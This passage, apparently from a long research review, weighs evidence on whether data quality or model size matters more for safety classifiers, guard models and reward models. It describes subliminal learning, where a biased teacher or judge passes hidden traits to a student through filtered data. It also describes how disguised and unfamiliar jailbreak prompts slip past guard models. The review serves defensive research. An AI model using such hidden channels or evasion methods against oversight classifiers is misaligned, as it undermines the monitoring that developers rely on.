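- The model that writes the examples can be small. Lee and colleagues tried six, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. All of them improved on plain distillation, and the smallest gave the best AUPRC.
- Some of the gain needs no writer at all. Swapping and deleting words in existing examples produced half of HarmAug's improvement in AUPRC, though it lowered F1.
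- Cleaning can replace some synthetic data. In the Apple experiments, cleaning the original data gave F1 scores at least as high as adding a million synthetic queries. The synthetic queries gave a better AUPRC on OpenAI's data and ToxicChat.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 image, audio and language networks, some of them with a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. This control often improved accuracy more than a real teacher did, perhaps because it discouraged overconfidence. A student's improvement under distillation therefore doesn't prove that it learned anything from the teacher. However, most of the students were the same size as their teachers, and none was a safety classifier.

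These results suggest that a large model doesn't have to write the data, but they don't show whether one has to label it. A few more random errors in the teacher's labels would probably do little harm. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a 395-million-parameter guard model lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of its training labels that were corrupted. But a weaker teacher's errors are unlikely to be random, and the student will learn the systematic ones.

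### Inherited mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared how often students and independently trained networks agreed with the teacher. Where distillation had made a clear difference, agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. This is partly to be expected, since an independent network already gets most of the right answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise, but would not learn the teacher's particular mistakes by itself. They also deliberately gave a teacher one specific error, and its students copied it.

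Labels from another source can reduce the errors a student picks up from its teacher. The HarmAug student did far better on ToxicChat than its teacher, even with plain distillation, probably because half of its training loss came from WildGuardMix's own labels. Google's student learns only from its teacher, so it has no such correction.

Independent labels matter for testing too. The judge in Google's live test was another Gemini model, which Kumar and colleagues gave a different architecture from the teacher's to reduce shared blind spots. On disputed cases, it agreed with a panel of policy experts more often than individual experts did. But if every Gemini model misses some kind of offensive ad, the live test would count those ads as harmless.

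In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts for training much smaller student models. They then tested the teacher and students on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources. The students matched the teacher on adversarial text but fell behind on a set of cleaner prompts. The smallest generative student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%. The test had only about 600 harmless prompts, so this is a difference of about six prompts and could easily be due to chance.

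### Traits that pass through filtered data

A teacher can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment on this effect, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

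The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and in 91.1% after training on the biased teacher's numbers. After training on an unbiased teacher's numbers, it chose cats in 2.9%.

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student through seemingly unrelated data, such as numbers, mainly when both start from the same base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting parameters can learn to reproduce those numbers through a similar shift, which also gives it the preference. In a model with different parameters, training on the same numbers usually doesn't produce a shift related to cats.

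The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters and appeared only with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, and only at some matrix sizes. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

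The same thing can happen when the teacher only judges. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote lists of numbers and a biased copy of the same model chose between them. Training on those choices moved the student towards the animal the judge was biased towards, and reversing the choices moved it away. The method scored each list by how much the bias changed the judge's rating of it, which makes the signal stronger than in ordinary labelling. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a biased judge's ordinary scores as the reward. They found clear transfer in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animal and type of text, though the shifts were small. A preference for rude or harsh answers also passed from judge to student. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

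These experiments showed preferences passing from one chatbot to another, and did not test whether blind spots pass between guard models. This kind of transfer is also less likely for the HarmAug and Google students because their base models differ from their teachers'. The risk is greater when a developer uses one copy of a model to label or judge the training data for another copy.

For such a developer, filtering is a weak safeguard. A content filter can remove visible problems, such as mislabelled or irrelevant queries, but each list of numbers in these experiments looked harmless. Using a different base model for the teacher helps but doesn't guarantee protection. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that some hidden traits pass between model families despite filtering.

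Filtering examples by their influence on the model works somewhat better than filtering them by content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to the unwanted preference and removed those that contributed most. With one Qwen model, this eliminated a preference for dogs but only weakened one for elephants, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for such differences. The method also requires knowing which trait to look for.

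Mixing in data from other teachers doesn't require that knowledge. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the transfer, but its own experiments show that adding clean data can also strengthen a hidden effect. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate teacher on each source of data. The teachers then write new training examples together, and a word becomes more likely only to the extent that all of them support it. This method suppressed hidden animal preferences while keeping a skill that every source taught. It can't remove a fault that all the teachers share, so a developer who gets every label from the same popular guard model would gain little from it.

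## Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the size of the model

Claim 3 is that a larger overseer does little better than a small one when both learn from equally good data. Training several sizes of a model on the same examples tests this directly. Google's ads experiment did this with two sizes, and the larger model gained much more from good labels. Other studies cover up to six sizes, the largest with more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

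In these experiments, "the same data" means the same fine-tuning data. Larger models also tend to know more from pre-training, so part of what a developer gains by choosing a larger model comes from that broader knowledge.

### Anthropic's classifiers for chemical-weapons requests

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the predecessor of Anthropic's two-stage system. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model write training examples for each topic. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it.

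They varied three things separately and compared recall at fixed false-positive rates:

- Model size: they trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. Recall rose consistently with size.
- Amount of data: they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet, on subsets of the examples. More data substantially improved recall.
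- Augmentation: they added altered copies of examples that keep the original meaning. More kinds of alteration generally helped, in a test that used a quarter of the training data.

Claim 3 therefore fails here, although larger and more varied datasets also helped. The researchers changed one factor at a time, so the experiment can't show whether better data would narrow the gap between small and large classifiers.

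The most informative result comes from a test by Sharma and colleagues on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used methods absent from the augmented training data. Input classifiers caught these less often than attempts using familiar methods, but the drop was smaller for larger models.

At all or nearly all sizes, output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the answers these attacks produced weren't necessarily new to the output classifiers, even though the attacks were new to the input classifiers. Some of the attacks also made the chatbot write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

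The same project offers some support for claim 2. The first version of the system used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the second version, the researchers switched to Haiku, greatly extended the list of permitted topics, added more augmentation and recalibrated the thresholds. When they applied this method to the first version's rules, fewer attacks succeeded and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.7%. But they had deliberately made the first version strict, and the attackers who wrote the test prompts had never tried to beat the second.

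### Six sizes of a guard model for written-out reasoning

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is harmless. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models to check this reasoning. The training set had 7,000 examples, mostly labelled by a vote of three language models, and the test set had 2,200 examples labelled by people. The labels were safe, harmful and "potentially harmful", which means the reasoning hints at a dangerous method without giving usable instructions.

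They then trained six sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same procedure. For F1, "potentially harmful" traces count as harmful, and the third column shows accuracy on those borderline traces alone.

| Parameters | F1 | Accuracy on borderline traces | Seconds per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.801 | 65.4% | 9.3 |
| 1.5B | 0.848 | not reported | 10.3 |
| 3B | 0.873 | 76.8% | 13.0 |
| 7B | 0.885 | 81.2% | 14.0 |
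| 32B | 0.895 | 83.7% | 22.6 |
| 72B | 0.901 | not reported | 30.3 |

F1 rises with each increase in model size, but the gains shrink quickly. The sixfold increase from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters added 7.2 points, while the 24-fold increase from 3 to 72 billion added 2.8. The last two gains, of 1.0 and 0.6 points, are each small enough to be due to chance on a test of this size.

Accuracy on borderline traces levelled off more slowly than F1. Between 3 and 32 billion parameters, it rose by 6.9 points, while F1 rose by 2.2. Li and colleagues recommend models with 1 to 3 billion parameters as the best compromise, because the 72-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as long per trace as the 3-billion one and needs 24 times the memory. Their advice is reasonable if most traffic is clear-cut, but less so if the guard model is there mainly to catch borderline cases.

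### Three sizes and four mixtures of data

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and training data. They combined four public safety datasets and had GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, then trained Llama models of three sizes to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows F1 scores for recognising harmful prompts. The paper lists only the number of examples in each mixture, not which datasets it contains, but the totals match the full set with one source left out.

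| Training data | Examples | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without BeaverTails | 100,358 | 76.09 | 77.70 | 77.83 |
| Without Aegis | 116,746 | 78.51 | 79.16 | 80.21 |
| Without ToxicChat | 124,743 | 78.22 | 79.48 | 80.13 |
| All four | 127,544 | 78.57 | 80.00 | 80.35 |

The largest model beats the smallest by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every row, so improving the mixture barely changed the gap. The additive scaling law predicts this, but Google found otherwise.

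Adding BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled chatbot answers, raised F1 by 2.3 to 2.5 points at every model size, more than the gain from using eight times as many parameters. The smallest model with all four datasets scored higher (78.57) than the largest one without BeaverTails (77.83), which supports claim 2. Which source was missing mattered more than the number of examples. Leaving out either of the other two sources changed F1 by less than a point.

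The gain from size also varies across tests. After another round of training on hard examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 points higher than the smallest model on ToxicChat and about 2 points higher on both OpenAI's moderation data and WildGuardMix's test prompts. On HarmBench, a set of 239 harmful prompts, it scored 4.5 points lower.

When Liu and colleagues trained on the labels alone, without GPT-4o's explanations, the average score over three tasks fell as model size increased, from 74.7 to 72.7 to 67.5. With explanations, it rose with size, from 81.0 to 81.9 to 83.3. The decline without explanations is more likely due to a problem with the label-only training than to larger models needing richer data before their size is useful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on the labels from Liu and colleagues' corpus and reached 81.4.

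Wrong test labels may also hide part of the benefit of size. Liu and colleagues had three people review cases where their guard model disagreed with the official label, and correct any wrong labels. On harmful prompts, the gap between the smallest and largest models grew from 3.4 points to 6.1. An increase is expected, because random errors in test labels shrink the gap between two classifiers. But the size of the increase is unreliable, because the reviewers looked only at apparent mistakes by the researchers' own model and saw its explanations while they decided. The corrections therefore favoured that model, and Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point from them.

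### Small models that match larger ones

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* provides the clearest evidence against the importance of size. LeanGuard, its 395-million-parameter classifier, was trained on the GuardReasoner corpus without the explanations. It is an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions and outputs a verdict without writing anything. Its average F1 over 13 benchmarks grouped into three tasks was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 82.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version. When trained on a quarter of the corpus, LeanGuard scored 81.4.

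LeanGuard's comparison shows that a small model can match a larger one on these benchmarks. It doesn't show that size has no effect, because the encoder also differs from the Llama models in design and has newer pre-training. Among the HarmAug students, which are also encoders, every increase in size improved the scores. LeanGuard's comparison also omits the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 84.1 in its developers' tests.

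LeanGuard costs less to run mostly because it doesn't write out its reasoning. The paper estimates a saving of about 100 times over the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which has only about three times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In a controlled test, one Llama model reached an F1 of 81.35 when trained with explanations and 81.42 when trained without them. A developer could therefore drop the reasoning first and spend some of the saving on a larger classifier.

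The paper suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. They may also be too easy for a larger model to help. LeanGuard matched the 1-billion-parameter model even when it could read only the first 512 tokens of each text. It did worse than the two larger models on HarmBench's chatbot answers, some of which respond to disguised requests. Its F1 there was 81.6, compared with 84.5 and 85.7 for the larger models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning model it was compared with caught 10.1% of harmful items, and LeanGuard caught 44.8%, which is much better but still less than half.

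Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, compared Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on texts about mental health. GPT-3.5 rewrote each original post into safe, borderline and unsafe versions, which the models then classified with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The three smaller models had similar accuracy (80%, 78% and 81%, in order of size), while the largest reached 87%.

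Accuracy at naming the type of harm depended more on model size. On the three most common types, average accuracy rose from 33% for the smallest model to 65%, 76% and 84% for the larger ones. The smallest model got every suicide text right and every text about drugs or violence wrong, the same result as labeling every text suicide.

After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 86%, slightly ahead of the largest model. But Pinzuti and colleagues fine-tuned only the small model, so the result supports claim 2 and can't test claim 3. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate on suicide and self-harm, where a miss is most serious, scoring 81% compared with about 96% for the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 wrote all the texts on request, so fine-tuning may have taught the small model GPT-3.5's way of writing each category as well as the categories themselves.

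### Reward models

For reward models, the effect of size depends on what makes one answer better than another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each pair, the better answer was the one with more net votes from users. As training went on, the researchers measured the models' penalty on three kinds of test:

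- Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but are wrong, incomplete or off the topic. More data helped models of every size.
- Objective tests have a known correct answer, for example in maths or code. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the hardest, while the largest improved on all of them.
- Subjective tests record which answer people or GPT-4 liked better. More data didn't help at any size, and the two larger models scored about the same.

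On the objective tests, extra data helped only models large enough to learn from it. This contradicts the additive scaling law, under which more data reduces the error equally at every model size. Google's result with expert labels followed the same pattern as WorldPM, but the GuardReasoner grid did not, so the pattern probably depends on how difficult the judgment is.

The results on subjective tests were flat partly because the raters preferred long, heavily formatted answers. Larger models had a weaker preference for such answers, which lowered their agreement with the raters. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on human ratings, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Additional training data still didn't help after the correction.

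Wang and colleagues also trained the two larger models without the forum data, on three ordinary preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over the three datasets.

| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 65.7 | 73.9 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Attractive but flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 81.3 | 86.1 |
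| Human votes on chatbot answers | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Safety, harmless requests that look harmful (RM-Bench) | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Safety, genuinely harmful requests (RM-Bench) | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 68.4 | 66.5 |

The larger model did much better on knowledge, code and flawed answers. On safety, it improved almost entirely by recognising harmless requests that look harmful, where the error rate fell from 6.7% to 2.5%. Both models handled harmful requests almost perfectly. On RMB, the larger model did no better with any of the three datasets.

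On some of these tests, extra data made up for a smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the forum pairs and then on the smallest dataset scored 86.6 on flawed answers, ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model trained on the smallest dataset alone (83.1). The two were level on code, and the larger model scored almost 4 points higher on knowledge questions.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1 and the 8-billion-parameter model 72.8. The larger model gained 7 points on spotting factual errors, 8 on maths, and 12 on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It lost 4 points on recognising answers that stay on topic.

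On safety, the larger model scored 88.4 and the smaller 89.6, a difference of about five questions out of 450. This is only weak evidence that size doesn't help with safety, since the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models made many more mistakes on the same questions. The benefit of size may stop at around 8 billion parameters on this benchmark. Malik and colleagues were also cautious in designing safety questions where users might disagree about the right response, which probably removed some of the cases where a larger model would help most. They found that the choice of base model matters too, even within one family.

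### Borderline, disguised and unfamiliar inputs

Two guard models can have almost equal average scores even when they differ greatly on hard cases. For example, a hypothetical test set could contain 500 harmless messages, 450 obviously harmful ones, and 50 whose harm is disguised.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm caught | 441 of 450 | 441 of 450 |
| Disguised harm caught | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
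| Harmless messages flagged | 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Precision | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Recall | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| F1 | 0.930 | 0.961 |

The large model catches 90% of the disguised messages and the small one 30%. Only a tenth of the harmful messages are disguised, so this 60-point gap becomes a 6-point gap in overall recall. The gap in F1 is about half that, since precision hardly changes. Someone trying to get past the guard model will send only disguised messages, and the small model will miss seven times as many of them as the large one.

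The real differences are smaller but in the same direction. In *ReasoningShield*, the Qwen models with 3 and 32 billion parameters differed by 2.2 points in F1, while the error rate on borderline traces fell from 23.2% to 16.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested their guard models on unfamiliar inputs. The training data came from four open models, and the test set added reasoning from four commercial models. The table compares their two main guard models, both made from Llama 3.2, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same instructions but no fine-tuning. The last column covers commercial models' reasoning about questions from BeaverTails, which was not a source of training questions either.

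| Guard model | Familiar open models, F1 | Unfamiliar commercial models, F1 | Commercial models, BeaverTails questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1B | 89.4 | 77.7 | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |
| Not fine-tuned, 72B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 75.4 |

Tripling the size of the fine-tuned model added 2.4 points on familiar reasoning and 3.7 on unfamiliar reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the much larger model that had helped label its training data, but only on text from models represented in that data. It was slightly behind on text from new models and almost 11 points behind when the questions were new as well.

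A developer can make the unfamiliar text familiar by collecting examples from each new chatbot and retraining the small guard model on them. Until then, the larger model is the safer choice for a newly released chatbot. Retraining will always lag somewhat behind attackers who keep changing their methods.

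## Comparisons of released safety models of different sizes

Developers have released dozens of guard models and reward models, and anyone can run them on one test set and plot the scores against size. Many claims that size doesn't matter for safety classifiers come from such comparisons. These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments that train several sizes on the same data, because each developer chose its own training examples, definition of harm and threshold. If a 4-billion-parameter guard from one company beats a 12-billion-parameter guard from another, any of these differences could be the reason.

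Differing definitions of harm make these comparisons especially difficult. *GuardSet-X* (2025) reports that many guard benchmarks use ad hoc risk categories, and that the same category can mean different things in different fields. A guard model whose definition differs from the benchmark's loses points for verdicts that are correct under its own policy.

### A benchmark of 14 guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models with 110 million to 20 billion parameters on 79,331 prompts. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall, catching 84% of the harmful prompts. GPT-OSS Safeguard, the largest model, caught only 25%. The researchers conclude that size does not predict how well a guard detects harm.

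Their statistical evidence is the correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size, which was r = 0.21, with p = 0.48. The high p-value means that 14 models can't distinguish this correlation from zero. It doesn't mean that the true correlation is zero. Fisher's transformation gives the range of plausible values:

$$z = \text{artanh}(0.21) = 0.213, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{14-3}} = 0.302$$

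The 95% interval for z runs from −0.378 to 0.804, which corresponds to correlations from −0.36 to 0.67. The data are therefore compatible with larger guards being somewhat worse, with size making no difference, and with a strong benefit from size. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five would require about 85 guard models.

The result also depends heavily on individual models. Calculated from the published sizes and recalls, r would be about 0.4 without GPT-OSS Safeguard and about −0.1 without MetaHateBERT, a 110-million-parameter model that detects only hate speech.

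A ranking by recall alone favours guards with low thresholds. The table adds the false-positive rates that follow from the published precision and recall.

| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4B | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
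| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen Guard gives one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or controversial. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers recall from 83.97% to 46.75% and moves the model from first place to tenth. With "controversial" counted as unsafe, though, the model flags nearly half of the harmless prompts. Nemotron Safety, which has twice as many parameters, has the highest F1.

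The models differ in more than their thresholds. At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen Guard catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts as GPT-OSS Safeguard. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma also catches more than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard at a similar false-positive rate.

GPT-OSS Safeguard's result depends on the policy it was given, because the model labels content under whatever policy the developer supplies (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*). Harsh and colleagues supplied policy prompts for their own eight categories of harm, which they based on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They don't publish the prompts, so readers can't judge how much of the low recall is due to their wording.

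The same model did much better in *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), where it came second among seven guards of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with an average F1 of 83.3. Both studies used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The model's F1 on it was 99.2 in *GLiNER Guard* and 90.8 in the other study, which kept only about half of the requests.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares sizes more cleanly, using the 20-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter version. On an internal test of judging content under several policies, the smaller model scored 43.6% and the larger 46.3%. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them scored 32.1% and 32.5%, respectively. Training for the task therefore added 11.5 points to the smaller model and 13.8 to the larger, while the trained model with six times as many parameters scored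 only 2.7 points higher than the other.

The test data in the 14-guard benchmark also favour some definitions of harm over others. About 85% of the prompts, including all the harmless ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if an automatic toxicity scorer gave it more than 0.5. More than half of the texts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so many labels depend on small differences in the score. The models' ranking changed little when the researchers moved the cutoff, but every cutoff relied on the same scorer.

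Llama Guard caught only 22% of the unsafe texts in this collection, but 92% to 93% of the requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench. GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 83% of the StrongREJECT requests and Qwen Guard caught 55%, although Qwen Guard ranked higher overall. The StrongREJECT subset has only 154 prompts, so it barely affects the overall ranking, which mostly measures agreement with a toxicity scorer.

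### Smaller versions that beat larger ones

Comparing two sizes from the same family removes some of the differences between developers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and found inverse scaling in two families, where the smaller version did better. The last column gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight.

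| Guard model | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts allowed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 59.6% |

Overall accuracy is misleading because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7%, higher than seven of the ten models. The small Llama Guard flagged many more harmful prompts than the large one, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. When harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally, its lead in accuracy shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3. Most of the apparent inverse scaling in this family therefore comes from the small model's lower threshold for flagging prompts.

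The small ShieldGemma keeps a lead of about 5.5 points with equal weights. But its overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young tried seven wordings of the instructions. Young didn't test the larger version this way, so a prompt better suited to it might close the gap.

Other results point the opposite way. Wizwand's *Binary safety classification on Nemotron Query*, a page that collects published scores, lists an F1 of 72 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 49 for the 1-billion-parameter version. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, score between 78 and 81. An aggregator's figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that how the models in a family rank can depend on the test.

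The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy of the guards in Young's study, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 new prompts written for the study. The published figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets can't explain the drop. The public set included 500 harmless prompts, while the new set was almost entirely harmful.

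Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. The new prompts may also be harder, since they were designed to test the guards' weaknesses. The study can't separate these explanations. With 145 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Young suggests that developers consider smaller guards because they may handle unfamiliar prompts better. The 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian and the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard had the smallest drops, at 6.5 and 9.9 points. But they also flagged the most harmless prompts, over a third each, and a guard that flags many prompts does relatively well on the new set because 93% of it is harmful. The small ShieldGemma lost its lead over the larger version on the new prompts, scoring 27.6% to 29.7%.

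### Compact models that come close to large ones

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest cases for a small guard. The model is a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder that takes the text together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once. Its average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best large guard, a 7-billion-parameter model. On four sets of chatbot answers it averaged 82.7, compared with 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averaged 69.6 on the prompts and 66.5 on the answers. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training and specialisation matter more than scale alone.

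The result for answers depends heavily on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5 and the next best model scored 70.5. On the other three benchmarks, GLiGuard averaged 82.1 and Qwen3Guard averaged 88.6. GLiGuard's weakest result was 74.3 on XSTest, which tests whether a guard can tell harmless text with alarming words from harmful text. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 94.7 on the same benchmark.

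Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that their model is oversensitive to words such as "punish" and can miss harmful requests inside long stories. They chose the rule for combining its outputs by comparing F1 on the same benchmarks they report. This choice raised the average F1 for prompts by 0.7 points.

A review of GLiGuard's errors found many doubtful benchmark labels. For example, one benchmark labels the question "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe, probably because of the conversation it came from. Such labels can make a larger model's advantage look smaller than it is.

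GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, compared with 421 milliseconds for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took only 85 milliseconds, because it outputs its verdict as a single word.

GLiNER Guard, a separate family built on the same earlier encoder, is further from matching larger guards. Its largest version, with 209 million parameters, has an average F1 of 76.9, above the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (75.3) but well below the best 8-billion-parameter guard (86.4). It trails that best guard most on multilingual chatbot answers, scoring 58.9 against 79.2.

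Minko and colleagues accept that large guards are better at judging answers, multilingual text and long inputs. They recommend using their model as a first stage that passes uncertain cases to a larger one. They also report that their models lead in efficiency, measured as F1 divided by the logarithm of the parameter count. By that measure, a 145-million-parameter guard with an F1 of 71 would score the same as an 8-billion-parameter guard with an F1 of 86, so a high score is weak evidence of how much harm a guard would miss.

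In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained small encoders as reward models on public preference pairs and compared them with a 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. The encoders included separate specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
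| One general model, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The 400-million-parameter specialists match the large model on reasoning, come fairly close on safety and are far behind on chat. Pan admits that the test conditions differ, because the small models see both answers together and pick one, while RewardBench's official procedure doesn't let a model see both. Each specialist also has to be given the right kind of question, which is easy with a benchmark sorted by topic. Pan tried to merge the specialists into one model by averaging their weights, but the merged model did not perform well in every area.

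Among the specialists, going from 150 to 400 million parameters about halved the error rate on safety, from 21.6% to 10.7%. This supports claim 2 for reasoning, with the reservation about format, but counts against claim 3.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* avoids some of the problems in the 14-guard benchmark. Artificial Analysis ran this comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose own guards are among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. Each guard classified the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardMix's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. The article prints every instruction and policy text, and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard received the same policy. It also reports recall separately from the share of harmless prompts allowed, so readers can see whether a guard gained its score by flagging more prompts.

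Test conditions still differed between models. Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a guideline broader than the four categories Google advertises for it. Nvidia's models ran with Nvidia's own templates, which suited them better. The main score is the average F1 over the three datasets, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. Some of the ranked guards were trained on WildGuardMix's training data, which may give them an advantage on its test prompts.

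### Overlap between training and test data

When test questions appear in the training data, a small model can look as good as a large one. If a model has memorised a share c of the test and answers the rest with accuracy s, it scores

$$\text{measured accuracy} = c + (1-c)s.$$

Suppose a large model is right on 90% of new questions and a small one on 80%. If both have memorised 40% of the test, they score 94% and 88%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If only the small model has memorised those questions, it scores 88% to the large model's 90%, so the two models look nearly equal.

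Training data can overlap with a benchmark without containing exact copies of its examples. GLiGuard's training data came from WildGuardMix, and the WildGuardMix test set was one of GLiGuard's benchmarks. In the experiment that trained one guard separately on three datasets, each version led by 6 to 13 points on the test set from its own source. GLiGuard also scored 85.2 on Aegis 2.0, which was not part of its training data, so overlap can't account for all of its success.

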